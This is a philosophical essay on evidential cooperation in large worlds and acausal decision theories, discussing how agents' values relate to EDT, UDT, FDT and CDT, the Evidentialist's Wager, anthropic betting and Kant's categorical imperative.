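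Oesterheld also describes a kind of value that moral philosophers rarely discuss, a consequentialist concern that people follow non-consequentialist rules. Most people who would never kill also want others to commit fewer murders, and many who avoid lying strongly dislike it when others lie. A distant cooperator cannot help you keep your own promises, but she may be able to build a society whose members keep theirs. If you care about that, you could gain from ECL.

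This reply makes the first condition much weaker. If only some of an agent's wants must concern the state of the world, nearly every human meets the condition. Agents can also keep their rules, since someone who never lies can take part through honest acts.

It does less to show that people's concerns extend far enough. A man who dislikes lying in his family and his country may feel nothing about liars in another galaxy. Oesterheld's evidence about ponds and charities suggests that many people's concern fades with distance, and he does not show that their concern about broken rules fades more slowly.

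ECL's influence is also limited to the part of a person's life that her universe-wide values control. Finnveden addresses people who have some universe-wide values among others, which he thinks describes most humans more realistically, and advises them on what that component of their values should "advocate and bargain for." If a woman gives 10% of her income to whatever she thinks does the most good, and would not give more however much good it did, ECL may change where the 10% goes but has no effect on the other 90%. Finnveden similarly says that learning how large the future might be has already made him about as altruistic as abstract arguments about high stakes can make him, so the additional stakes from ECL make little difference to how altruistic he is. He also says he has not worked out whether agents with only partly universe-wide values face special difficulties in cooperating with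 agents whose values are entirely universe-wide.

Mixed values therefore let many more people take part than the survey suggests. A rule-follower who joins does so for the sake of whatever she cares about in the distant world, so mixed values don't give anyone a non-consequentialist reason to take part.

### Help without repayment

In ordinary cooperation, people tend to exclude those who cannot reciprocate. ECL doesn't require the particular agents a participant helps to reciprocate, because her benefit comes from what her choice indicates about other agents in general.

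Oesterheld shows this with a game he calls the donation ladder. The players are on a long list, reason alike, and care only about their own bank balances. A player who cooperates adds $5 to the payoff of the next player on the list, and a player who defects adds $2 to her own. No player knows her position. Money only moves down the list, so a player can never receive anything from the person she helps. But she probably has somebody above her, and if she cooperates, that person has probably cooperated too. If the correlation is perfect, cooperating is evidence that she gains $5, while defecting gets her $2.

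The argument is weaker if the players know their positions in the list. The first player has nobody above her and gains by defecting. The second can foresee this and so has no reason to expect $5, and each later player can reason the same way. Players who settled on a policy before learning their positions would avoid the problem.

A man named Luca faces a similar situation across universes. He cares mainly about conscious experience and believes that ordinary computation cannot produce it. He also believes that many universes consist of nothing but computation. Their inhabitants can reason about Newcomb's problem without being conscious, and they may care about what happens in his universe, where he could further their values while giving up little. They can do nothing for him, since he doesn't care what happens in theirs. Oesterheld thinks that Luca should help them anyway. If he does,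 other agents, including some he could never help, are more likely to further his values.

Oesterheld recommends that participants ignore only those agents who never cooperate on the basis of correlated choices, because every participant knows that this rule will not exclude her. Stricter rules are risky because an agent who looks for reasons to leave others out has evidence that others are looking for reasons to leave her out.

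Suppose a follower of CDT loves art and wants there to be more of it everywhere. Cooperators who make art on distant planets are doing what she wants, but she has no reason to give anything in return, because nothing she does will cause anyone there to make more. Her values are universe-wide and she can receive help, so only her decision theory keeps her from taking part. Cooperators may leave her out of their calculations, but they cannot easily stop her from benefiting, because they promote values rather than help particular individuals. If some cooperators love art, she will gain from the art that others make for them.

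A follower of EDT cannot take advantage of the others in this way. If she talks about cooperation but keeps her resources for herself, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same. Oesterheld concludes that only sincere attempts to help bring the full benefit.

The claim about participation has a limit, however, because the players on the ladder are purely selfish and still have a reason to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a universe with many hidden civilisations, none of which knows how powerful it is compared with the rest. One of them discovers a much weaker civilisation whose resources it could seize. Even if the discoverers' leaders care only about their own people, they have a reason to hold back, because attacking would be evidence that a stronger civilisation which found them would attack too. That stronger civilisation could physically reach the people the leaders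 care about. An agent needs to care about distant places only when the counterparts who might help her are all too far away to affect her, as they are in ECL.

### Who turns up

An acausal decision theory can seem to imply consequentialist values if only people with those values take part in ECL. Suppose that 1,000 people use the theory, and only the 250 with universe-wide consequentialist values take part. Every participant then has those values, but only a quarter of the theory's users do.

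If we now add 1,000 followers of CDT, 250 of whom also have universe-wide values, we can't infer anything about a person's values from their decision theory in the combined population. But a visitor who met acausal reasoners only at meetings about ECL would find that all of them had universe-wide values, compared with a quarter of the CDT followers she met elsewhere. She might well conclude that acausal reasoning leads people to care about the whole universe.

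Suppose that another 500 users of the acausal theory also take part, and that they live mainly by rules but care somewhat about distant places. There would then be 750 participants, two thirds of them mainly rule-followers. Every participant would still have some consequentialist value, but most would no longer be consequentialists in the way that a utilitarian is.

### How values can favour a decision theory

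In these examples, the agent's decision theory is given, and the question is which values make it useful. Her values may also give her a reason to act on an acausal theory she thinks is probably false. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue for this in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), which considers an altruist who is unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct.

The main example in "The Evidentialist's Wager" is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes contain doses of a cure for a fatal disease. One box always contains one dose. The other contains ten doses if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and none otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, then under EDT taking one box saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life whatever the predictor has done. An agent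 with 1% confidence in EDT and 99% in CDT might weigh these differences by her confidence in each theory. She would then compare 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 with 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and take both boxes.

Now suppose that she has counterparts elsewhere who face the same choice. Under CDT they don't affect the calculation, because she does not cause what they do. Under EDT they add to the stakes. If her taking one box makes it one percentage point more likely that a given counterpart does too, each counterpart adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives. With 1,025 counterparts, the total difference under EDT is 99 lives. Weighted by her 1% credence in EDT, that is 0.99 lives, exactly enough to balance the case for two boxes under CDT. With any more counterparts, she should take one box, even though she is 99% confident that CDT is correct. MacAskill and colleagues consider this number modest. They cite an estimate that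 Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ human lives in the future, and only a tiny fraction of these people would need to approach such problems the way she does.

The same reasoning applies to cooperation. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that an agent has a credence of 0.1 in EDT and 0.9 in CDT. Defecting causes a gain of 5 units of whatever she values. She has N counterparts, and each one's cooperation is worth 2 units to her. Write d for the difference that her own cooperation makes to the probability that a given counterpart cooperates. Under EDT, cooperating is better than defecting by 2dN − 5 units. Under CDT, it is worse by 5. If she weights each figure by her credence, she should cooperate when

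0.1 × (2dN − 5) > 0.9 × 5, that is, when dN > 25.

If d is 0.01, she needs more than 2,500 counterparts. Someone certain of EDT would need more than 250, because her condition is dN > 2.5. In general, dN must exceed 2.5 divided by the agent's credence in EDT. With the billion correlated agents of Oesterheld's illustration and d still at 0.01, dN is ten million, and a credence of one in a million would be enough. MacAskill and colleagues state their general principle more cautiously, saying that hedging is appropriate when the stakes differ greatly and the credences do not.

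N is the number of counterparts whose cooperation is worth something to the agent. If she is an egoist and distant acts never affect her, N is 0. Cooperating then leaves her 5 units worse off under both theories, so she defects whatever her credences are.

MacAskill and colleagues state their conclusion for altruistic agents, but the same arithmetic can apply to agents who aren't altruistic. The paperclip queen would be in the same position if she had thousands of counterparts in other universes who also wanted paperclips and faced Newcomb's problem with boxes of paperclips. But she gains only when somebody makes paperclips, whereas an impartial altruist gains even when a distant egoist receives a cure for her own disease, though the egoist wasn't trying to benefit the altruist. So an impartial altruist will usually have a larger N than agents with narrower concerns.

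On this argument, an agent's values influence which decision theory she acts on, not the other way round. An altruist may stay 90% confident in CDT all her life and still act as a follower of EDT would. Altruists might therefore take one box more often than egoists do, even if no one has ever changed their values because of a decision theory. MacAskill and colleagues say that the argument works equally well for someone who is unsure between CDT and FDT.

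### Objections to the wager

MacAskill and colleagues argue that someone unsure which decision theory is correct should hedge between them. This is not obvious, since perhaps she should simply do what the correct theory recommends, whether or not she knows which it is. One of their examples is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty. Under CDT it makes no difference whether she takes that box along with the opaque one, but under EDT she stands to lose $980,000 by doing so. It seems clear that she should leave the empty box alone, even if she is 90% confident in CDT. In another example, a book from the future proves which theory is correct and costs $5, and ten lives may depend on her choice. It would be reckless not to buy the book, even though under either theory, paying for it and then acting is worse than acting without it.

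They admit that hedging leads to a regress. If we should be uncertain about decision theories, we should also be uncertain about the rules for handling that uncertainty, and then about the rules for choosing those rules. One possible rule is to follow whichever theory you find most probable, which involves no hedging. They do not solve this problem, and they treat their conclusion as conditional on some solution that permits hedging.

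Another objection is that nobody can compare what is at stake under two theories. This is a serious problem for people torn between moral theories. A consequentialist and a deontologist disagree about whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others, and there is no obvious common scale for measuring how strongly each theory favours its answer. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is much easier for decision theories. The agent has one set of values, and EDT and CDT differ only in the probabilities by which she multiplies them, so she can measure both sides in lives. This reply depends on values being independent of decision theory, which is also why a sadist can follow EDT.

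A critic might respond that this way of comparing stakes gives EDT an unfair advantage over CDT, like the one total utilitarianism can get over average utilitarianism. Average utilitarians care about the average welfare of everyone who exists, and total utilitarians care about the sum. Suppose we set the scale so that the two theories agree about how much is at stake in a world with one person. In a world of n people, an extra unit of welfare for each is then worth n times as much to the total utilitarian. Someone who hedged between the two theories would nearly always side with the total theory, and some philosophers think this shows that we chose the wrong scale.

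MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case in which the stakes are lower under EDT. One box certainly contains $10,000 for a good charity, and an opaque box may contain $20,000 for it. As in Newcomb's problem, the agent can take only the opaque box or both, and the predictor is 99% reliable. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half the money. He always chooses as she does, and gives what he receives to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Under CDT the twin is irrelevant, and taking both boxes is better by $10,000. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box would be better by $9,600 without the twin, but his donation halves that advantage to $4,800. So the stakes are not always higher under EDT, and depend on which correlations the agent believes in.

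The evil twin also raises a difficulty about distant counterparts, because many of them may reason as the agent does but want the opposite of what she wants, and others may tend to choose the opposite of what she chooses. MacAskill and colleagues reply that it would be a striking coincidence if such agents exactly balanced the helpful ones. If they outnumbered the helpful ones, the stakes under EDT would still be high, but a follower of EDT would take both boxes.

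This reply seems incomplete, because the agent has to know whether her helpful or her harmful counterparts are more numerous. If she has no idea, her choice is equally good evidence of good and bad events far away, and the expected stakes under EDT need not rise. She does have a little evidence that the helpful ones are more numerous, since she is herself an example of an agent who reasons as she does and shares her values. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate mainly with those who share their values, she has much more evidence. His suggestion would then weaken the case for ECL, which needs counterparts with different values, and strengthen the wager, which works best with counterparts who share hers.

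An infinite universe raises a further problem. If infinitely many counterparts each save lives, the total is infinite whether each saves ten or one. By ordinary arithmetic, a follower of EDT should then be indifferent between taking one box and taking both. MacAskill and colleagues use a principle called Expected Catching Up, under which one act is better than another if it has a higher expected value within every region centred on the agent above some size. Taking one box is then better under EDT, provided that correlated agents outnumber anti-correlated ones in every sufficiently large region. The stakes under EDT also grow without limit as the regions expand, while those under CDT stay the same, so any credence in EDT above zero will eventually be enough to favour taking one box.

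Because the principle gives weight to who is near the agent, its ranking can reverse if we move the same people to different places without changing anyone's welfare. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and everyone is equally well off in both. Amanda Askell has shown that those who keep the Pareto principle, along with some other plausible assumptions, must accept that many infinite worlds cannot be ranked against each other. MacAskill and colleagues therefore restrict their conclusion about infinite worlds to people who want to avoid that result.

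### Average utilitarians

One kind of altruist, the average utilitarian, may have to refuse the wager if she is unsure how many people exist. She thinks the value of a world is the average lifetime welfare of everyone in it. If she knows how many people exist, the wager works for her as it does for others, because dividing every figure by the population size does not change which is larger.

In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Christian Tarsney argues that a minuscule probability of solipsism can determine nearly all of an average utilitarian's choices. Solipsism here is the hypothesis that she is the only being with any welfare. If it is true, 5 more units of welfare for her raise the average by 5. In a world of ten billion people, they raise it by half a billionth of a unit. Tarsney allows that this might refute average utilitarianism, show that it needs a special decision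 theory, or amount to a new argument for egoism.

If solipsism is true, an agent has no counterparts, so N is 0. In the earlier illustration, the agent has a credence of 0.1 in EDT. Suppose she is an average utilitarian and the 5 units from defecting go to her. Let s be her probability for solipsism, and suppose that if solipsism is false, there are M people, of whom a fraction f are counterparts. After she weights the two decision theories by her credence in each, cooperating is better by (0.2dN − 5)/M if she is not alone and worse by 5 if she is. When M is very large and s is very small, she should therefore cooperate only if df is greater than about 25s. If one person in 10,000 is a counterpart and d is 0.01, her probability for solipsism must be below 4 in 100 million. For a total utilitarian with the same doubts, the condition is dN > 25/(1 − s), which hardly differs from the original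 threshold.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Saving average utilitarianism from Tarsney*, relies on the Self-Indication Assumption, under which a person should treat her own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist, in proportion to their number. The odds of a world of M people over a world of one then rise by a factor of M, and the probability of solipsism falls from s to roughly s/M. This cancels solipsism's advantage in the average utilitarian's calculation, so in the illustration her condition for cooperating becomes dN > 25/(1 − s), the same as the total utilitarian's. But the Self-Indication Assumption is controversial, partly because it implies that a person should be almost certain that the population is enormous before she has looked for anyone else.

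## Do updateless theories rule out self-centred values?

A woman who cares only that she herself does not lie can follow EDT or FDT. It is harder to see how she could follow updateless decision theory (UDT), because she would have to choose a policy as if she had not yet observed anything, including the things that tell her who and where she is. She seems to need that information to apply values that are only about herself.

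### A utility function without "I"

In McAllister's formula for UDT, U has to assign a single number to every history of the world. Suppose a history contains two exact copies of an agent, and the copy in room 1 receives 10 units of pleasure while the copy in room 2 receives none. An agent who wants only "that this copy of me does well" would value this history at 10 if she were in room 1 and at 0 if she were in room 2. She can't assign it a single number until she knows which room she is in, but under UDT she has to choose a policy without using that knowledge.

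In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) compares such copies to two nationalists in different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They state their preference in the same words but want different things, and their statements would differ if each named their country.

Indexical values also cause problems for an agent who foresees her own duplication. Suppose a machine is about to split an egoist into two people. It will then let one of them, picked at random, either take 1 unit of pleasure or give the other 2 units. Before the split, she thinks she has an even chance of becoming either person. She expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units if the chooser takes the pleasure and 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit if the chooser gives, so she hopes the chooser will give. But the chooser, like her, will care only about "me" and will take the 1 unit. If she could rewrite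 her motives before the split, she would have a selfish reason to stop caring only about "me".

Wei Dai has written that selfish values do not fit well with updateless decision theory, as the LessWrong user Beluga notes in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. An updateless agent can still have a utility function that ranks one copy of itself above another, as long as the ranking does not change with what the agent observes, but it cannot have one that favours whichever copy it finds itself to be.

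### Naming a favourite

An egoist can therefore try to stay selfish by replacing "me" with a name. If only one Alice will ever exist, Alice can assign each history a utility equal to the pleasure Alice gets in it. If she then follows UDT, she will look after herself much as any egoist would.

Names work less well when there are duplicates. Suppose two copies of Alice both value only the pleasure of the copy in room 1, and each can give up 1 unit of pleasure to give the other 3. If neither can see her room number, the best policy is to give, because the copy in room 1 then loses 1 and gains 3. If they can see the numbers, the best policy is for the copy in room 1 to keep her pleasure and the copy in room 2 to give hers up. The copy in room 2 does this willingly because she has the same utility function, but few people would call her selfish, since she values only the other copy's pleasure.

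The same method works for a person who cares about her own conduct. Alice can assign −1 to each history in which Alice lies and 0 to the rest. If she has no duplicates, she will refuse to lie even to prevent any number of lies by other people. So UDT, like EDT and FDT, does not entail consequentialist values.

The stricter aim "that I do not lie now" is harder to treat this way, because "now" refers to a new moment each time she thinks it. If she fixes "now" to a particular Tuesday, she will lie on Monday to avoid lying on that Tuesday. If she gives every date equal weight, she will tell one lie today to avoid two next week, which is what the duty forbids. A side constraint that bans every policy involving lying avoids this problem, because it covers all dates and all copies without naming any of them.

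It is less clear how a human's values could come to refer to her by name. Nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. She may instead have something like a computer's memory address, which refers to whatever that computer stores there. If someone clones the computer, both machines have the same address, but in each it refers to that machine's own memory. Human selfishness could easily work like this, since each of us feels only the pains of the body that contains our own brain. The address is then an indexical value, and a person who wanted to become updateless would have to replace it with something whose reference is fixed.

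She would also have to decide which of her past or present concerns to make permanent. Imagine an agent that begins by caring about everyone it might turn out to be, and stops caring about anyone whose observations differ from its own. After a few years it cares about a single person. If it makes its values permanent at that point, it will remain an egoist who cares only about that person. But it might instead decide that it should never have stopped caring about people because of what it happened to observe, and return to the values it had before its first observation, when it cared about everyone it might turn out to be.

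An egoist serves her present values better by keeping them fixed than by going back to impartial ones, so UDT gives her no reason to become impartial. Someone who does go back must think that observations are a bad basis for deciding whom to care about, which is an ethical opinion that a person who follows CDT could also hold.

### Betting on the number of copies

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory applies UDT and FDT to agents who don't know which copy they are or how many copies exist. One of his examples shows how such a theory uses an agent's values. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, and on tails it creates two identical people in separate, identical rooms. It offers each person a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she be willing to pay?

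Philosophers usually start by asking how confident she should be that the coin landed tails. Some say 1/2, since the coin is fair and she was certain to exist either way. Others follow the Self-Indication Assumption and say 2/3, since two of the three people she might be live in the tails world.

Armstrong points out that neither answer settles what she should do. Suppose she values the total money that everyone has. If she follows EDT and gives tails a probability of 1/2, she counts two purchases in the tails world, because her buying indicates that her copy buys too. If she follows CDT and gives tails a probability of 2/3, she counts only her own purchase. She will pay up to 2/3 of a pound in both cases, so an observer could not work out her probabilities or decision theory from her bets.

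He therefore uses only the probability of 1/2 that an outside observer would give to each result, along with the agent's values and the fact that identical people choose alike. If the price is x, the policy of buying is worth

to someone who values the total: ½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

to someone who values the average: ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x

The first sum is positive when x is below 2/3, and the second when x is below 1/2. The two agents have the same evidence and use the same theory, but one will pay a higher price because it counts the profit in the tails world twice.

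Average utilitarians pay more if the world contains other people. With n bystanders, buying raises the average by 2(1 − x)/(n + 2) on tails and lowers it by x/(n + 1) on heads. The highest acceptable price is then (2n + 2)/(3n + 4), which is 0.5 with no bystanders, about 0.57 with one and about 0.65 with ten. As n grows, this price approaches 2/3, the most a total utilitarian would pay.

Other agents also pay 2/3 for the coupon. One of Armstrong's examples is an agent devoted to a single cause, such as making paperclips. Another would rather eat a chocolate bar than let Cinderella have it, but doesn't mind which copy of herself eats it. She is altruistic only towards her copies, but since nobody else takes part in this bet, she chooses as a total utilitarian would. Her choice therefore doesn't show whether she cares about everyone equally.

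### What an egoist should pay

Armstrong finds selfishness harder to define than altruism. Even an egoist cares about her own future self, so she needs some account of who counts as herself. His example has two possible people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. A fair coin toss creates both of them on tails and just one on heads, with equal chances of it being either. The probability is therefore 1/4 that only Sleeping Beauty exists, 1/4 that only Snow White exists, and 1/2 that both do.

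A "physically" selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about that one individual. She is indifferent to a world that contains only Snow White, even though Snow White would have had exactly her thoughts. For her, the policy of buying is worth

¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x

and she pays up to 2/3. A "psychologically" selfish Sleeping Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist, but if only one person exists she values that person, whoever it is, because the person is psychologically identical to her. The second term becomes ¼ × (−x), the total is 0.5 − x, and she pays up to 1/2.

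These results have weaker support than the ones for altruists. Altruistic copies want the same things, so Armstrong can rely on the principle that an agent may commit herself in advance to a later choice. Selfish copies want different things, so he instead assumes that agents should choose alike in any two situations that offer the same possible combinations of choices with the same utilities. The psychologically selfish agent has the same payoffs as the average utilitarian, so under this assumption she should pay the same price. Armstrong admits that a causal decision theorist could object that the assumption presupposes evidential reasoning. He replies that we could treat it as a deal, since every selfish agent would benefit if all of them followed it.

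Beluga, responding to an earlier version of Armstrong's argument, thinks egoists should pay 2/3. Beluga imagines two cells, each with a gnome who is there before the coin toss and will adopt the goals of any human who appears in his cell. A human appears in one cell on heads and in both on tails. A gnome who doesn't know his cell number faces four equally likely situations, and a human appears in three of them. Two of those three follow tails, so he advises his human to pay up to 2/3. The human has no information that the gnome lacks, and Beluga sees no reason for her to ignore the advice.

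The same method gives wrong answers for altruists. If a gnome adopts the human's total utilitarian values only after seeing her in his cell, he will assign tails a probability of 2/3, count two purchases if the coin landed tails, and recommend paying up to 4/5. But if both gnomes have known all along that the humans will be total utilitarians, each already cares about the money in both cells, even if his own turns out to be empty. The gnomes then have a common goal before the toss, and the best advice they could agree on is to pay up to 2/3.

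In the comments on *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, Beluga also argues the opposite side, on behalf of an egoist who refuses to pay more than 1/2. This egoist would pay the predictor in counterfactual mugging, because the person who wins on heads and the person who loses on tails share a past self. But the humans created by the incubator have no common past, so the egoist sees no reason to identify with a stranger who would have occupied her cell if the coin had landed the other way.

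Another commenter replies that an egoist who doesn't know which cell she is in must either add up or average the payoffs to the people she might be, and that averaging has an odd result. If an egoist who averages learns her cell number, the most she will pay for the coupon rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the coupon's payout doesn't depend on cell numbers. This is a reason to prefer adding, but it doesn't show that the egoist misunderstands UDT. She and her critic disagree about which possible people count as her, and once they settle that, UDT determines what each of them should pay.

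Armstrong also concludes that selfishness is unstable. He thinks agents who can change their definition of selfishness will be motivated to do so. For example, the egoist who faces the splitting machine does better if she makes herself value both of the resulting people. This supports the claim that acausal reasoning can give an agent a reason to change her values. The change is small, though, since she has a reason to care about people who will come from her but no reason to share her chocolate with Cinderella.

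### Forgetting one's own values

John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in that society. An updateless agent already disregards much of what she knows about her position. If she also disregarded her knowledge of what she wants, she might have to give weight to everything she could have wanted.

An example from Oesterheld partly supports this. Two agents who reason alike will each receive the controls of a distant machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. The first likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the opposite taste. Each will be able to press either a button that sends herself some cake or one that sends the other agent 20% more. On the first day neither knows which flavour the machine makes, and on the second they learn that it is vanilla.

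Suppose that pressing the first button delivers one cake, and that a cake is worth 2 units of utility to an agent if it is the flavour they prefer and 1 unit if it is not. On the first day, the best rule that treats both agents alike is to send every cake to whoever likes its flavour more. If the flavour is vanilla, the second agent receives 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4 units to her, and the first receives nothing. Each agent has an even chance of receiving the cakes, so each expects 2.2 units. If they had kept their own cakes, each would have expected 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 units.

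Once the first agent learns that the machine makes vanilla, following the rule means giving up the 1 unit she could have had by keeping her cake. She would now prefer a rule under which each sends cake to the other, which would give her 1.2 units and the second agent 2.4. But on the first day, each agent would have expected only 1.8 units from that rule. Oesterheld concludes that they should commit to the original rule before they learn the flavour. An updateless agent would follow it without a commitment.

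The first agent adopted the rule because she expected it to bring her more utility, by her own utility function, than looking after herself would. She knew her own tastes throughout, so giving up all her cake to someone who will enjoy it more only looks like moral impartiality.

To test the full veil argument, suppose a coin toss decided who would rule a universe. Heads would have produced a king who wants only staples, but the coin landed tails and produced a queen who wants only paperclips. The queen has enough steel to make either 100 paperclips or 300 staples. The king would have had enough to make either 100 staples or 300 paperclips. They reason so similarly that either both would serve their own wants or both would serve the other's. If the queen is updateless, she compares these policies by how many paperclips she would have expected from each before the toss. Serving their own wants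 gives 0.5 × 100 = 50, and serving each other's gives 0.5 × 300 = 150. She therefore makes 300 staples, even though nobody in her universe wants them.

Now suppose the king's steel could only have become staples. Making staples would no longer bring the queen any paperclips in either case, so she makes 100 paperclips. But someone who didn't know whether she would want paperclips or staples, and gave each the same weight, would still make the staples, because 300 is more than 100.

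The two calculations differ in whose utility function they use. UDT's formula requires a utility function, and in McAllister's version it is the agent's own. The queen ignores the coin toss but still values paperclips. Someone behind the full veil has no values of her own, so she needs another utility function, which could be a weighted sum of all the ones she could have had. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem describes conditions under which such a sum is the right way to combine people's preferences, but UDT does not require her to combine them at all.

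She might instead aim to get "whatever I turn out to want". UDT cannot use this indexical value until somebody specifies which possible agents "I" covers and how many staples are worth one paperclip. The choice of agents matters a great deal, because if the veil hides from her whether she is a sadist, she must give some weight to torture. Armstrong also doubts that such a veil could hide whether one exists at all, which the queen would need in order to think of herself as someone who might have been the king.

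The veil argument therefore produces impartial values only if the person behind the veil wants to satisfy people impartially. Without that assumption, an updateless agent compromises only to the extent that doing so serves her own values. Oesterheld expects the weights in such a compromise to change little as people learn more, because nobody knows much about the multiverse as a whole and a rule that harms someone's values here may serve those values elsewhere. He still recommends that people who plan to cooperate become updateless before they learn anything that might change their minds.

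### Paying after the coin has landed

Counterfactual mugging shows how far UDT departs from another kind of consequentialism. An updateless agent hands over $100 after the coin lands tails, because paying was the best policy before the toss. But if a stranger who has tossed no coin and predicted nothing asks her for $100, she refuses, because she would gain nothing by paying.

In both cases, the only outcomes still possible are that she keeps her $100 or gives it up for nothing in return. According to separability, she should therefore make the same choice in both. An updateless agent violates separability because she pays in one case and refuses in the other. A follower of CDT or EDT who has seen the coin land tails refuses in both.

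The economists Peter Hammond and Mark Machina call separability "consequentialism", and in their sense UDT is less consequentialist than CDT or ordinary EDT.

Violating separability can still earn players more money. If the postal worker tells every player in the donation game that nearly all the others will defect, and they respond by defecting, each receives about $5. Oesterheld notes that players who have committed to cooperating whatever the postal worker says avoid this problem. An updateless player acts as if she had made such a commitment, and if all twenty players are updateless and similar enough, each receives $38.

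None of this depends on what the agent cares about. The case can be restated with lives instead of money. If the coin lands tails, an altruist can save one person. If it lands heads, the predictor will save a hundred people, provided she foresaw that the altruist would let the one person die on tails. After tails, an updateless altruist lets the person die, while an altruist who respects separability saves him. Both care only about how many people live, so both are consequentialists in the ethical sense.

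Someone who refuses to pay the predictor might say that she cares about the actual world, and that the world where the coin landed heads does not exist. UDT allows her to value dollars on heads less than dollars on tails. Since the coin is fair and the stakes are $10,000 on heads against $100 on tails, she refuses if she values a dollar on heads less than a hundredth as much as a dollar on tails. But she would have to hold this preference before the toss, and if the coin then landed heads, she would hardly care about the world she lived in.

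She probably means that she cares about whichever world turns out to be actual. "Actual" then works like the egoist's "me", since what it refers to depends on what she observes. UDT excludes her value and the egoist's for the same reason.

Purely selfish players can have reason to cooperate in the donation game, so the dispute between acausal theorists and their opponents isn't entirely about what to value. It is somewhat plausible, though, that their dispute over counterfactual mugging is about values.

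### Which counterparts each theory covers

| Theory | Limits on values | Counterparts whose choices matter |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | None beyond those of expected utility. An agent can learn who she is and then apply indexical values. | Anyone about whose choice her own gives evidence |
| FDT | The same as EDT if she chooses single acts after observing, and the same as UDT if she chooses policies | Anyone whose choice depends on the same decision function |
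| UDT | Excludes values whose object changes with what the agent observes | Correlated agents, including those in histories that her observations have ruled out |
| Superrationality | None beyond those of expected utility | Anyone who reasons similarly or, in Hofstadter's version, anyone rational who knows that the others are too |
| CDT after self-modification | None at the start, but the agent has reason to fix the values she holds when she modifies herself | Copies and predictions that others make from her later self |

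Superrationality is a pattern of reasoning that Oesterheld thinks works under most acausal theories, so it isn't an alternative to the theories in the first three rows. EDT potentially covers the most counterparts at any one time, because a weak statistical correlation is enough, but it stops covering them once the agent learns their choices. FDT covers exact copies, but it is unclear which other counterparts it covers.

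Armstrong offers a partial answer for agents who aren't identical. He uses the term "linking" for a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents might make, and calls a linking self-confirming if it comes true when both believe it. Suppose two people are devoted to the same cause, but each has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5 pence more. Both will buy if the price is below £2/3, and neither will if it is above £2/3 plus 5 pence, so at those prices they can still rely on choosing alike. At prices in between, the belief that they will choose alike is not self-confirming. Agents with somewhat different values can thus cooperate on some questions but not on others. When they must also divide a gain, they need an agreed way of sharing it, which Armstrong does not supply.

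CDT belongs in the table because its followers can have a reason to stop following it. Oesterheld imagines that a perfect predictor announces a donation game for the next day, with payoffs a thousand times larger. Overnight, the predictor will copy the player and use the copies as the other participants. Each participant receives $5,000 if all twenty defect and $38,000 if all cooperate. On the day of the game, the player can't affect her copies, so if she still follows CDT she will defect, and so will they. The evening before, however, she can affect all of them by changing herself before she is copied. CDT therefore recommends that she commit herself to cooperating by reading a book on self-hypnosis that the predictor has left her.

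She could also make one general change and resolve to always do what she would have committed to doing at the moment of the change. She will then act like an updateless agent towards any copy or prediction of her made afterwards. She will pay in counterfactual mugging if the predictor studied her after the change, but not if it studied her before. Distant civilisations did not get their way of reasoning from her, so the change gives her no reason to cooperate with them.

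There may be an exception if the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. On that interpretation, the universe constantly splits into branches, creating near-copies of every person. Oesterheld thinks a follower of CDT would then have reason to cooperate with a very large number of agents who branched off after her change. Thirty years later, some of them may have quite different values from hers, and she would have reason to help them too.

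## Is acausal reasoning closer to Kant than to consequentialism?

An updateless agent pays the predictor in counterfactual mugging, and a superrational player sends C in the donation game. Both look like people who keep a rule even when breaking it would benefit them. The player also asks what would happen if everyone like her chose as she does. This resembles the ethics of Immanuel Kant, whom textbooks usually present as the main opponent of utilitarianism. If the resemblance is more than superficial, acausal decision theories might lead people towards a morality of rules rather than caring about outcomes.

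The puzzle writer Martin Gardner invoked Kant when he played Hofstadter's game. In his reply, which Oesterheld reprints, he said he would choose D (defect) to maximise his money, but C (cooperate) to maximise his satisfactions, hoping that others did the same "by the Kantian imperative". He defected, with regret. Gardner thought the Kantian and profitable answers were different, whereas Hofstadter thought C was the profitable answer.

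### Kant's test and the donation game

Kant held that all our duties follow from a single principle, the categorical imperative. In its best-known version, the principle is that you should act only on a maxim that you can will to become a universal law. A maxim is a personal policy of the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to achieve E". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* gives a common way of applying the principle:

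1. State the maxim behind the act you are considering.
2. Imagine a law of nature by which every rational agent acts on that maxim in those circumstances.
3. Ask whether you can even conceive of acting on your maxim in such a world.
4. If you can, ask whether you could rationally will to act on it there.

One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone did this whenever it suited them, nobody would accept a promise, so he could not borrow money by making one. His maxim fails at step 3, so he must never act on it. A maxim of never helping anybody fails only at step 4. We can conceive of a world in which nobody helps, but Kant thinks no one can rationally will it, so we all have a duty to help others sometimes and to some extent.

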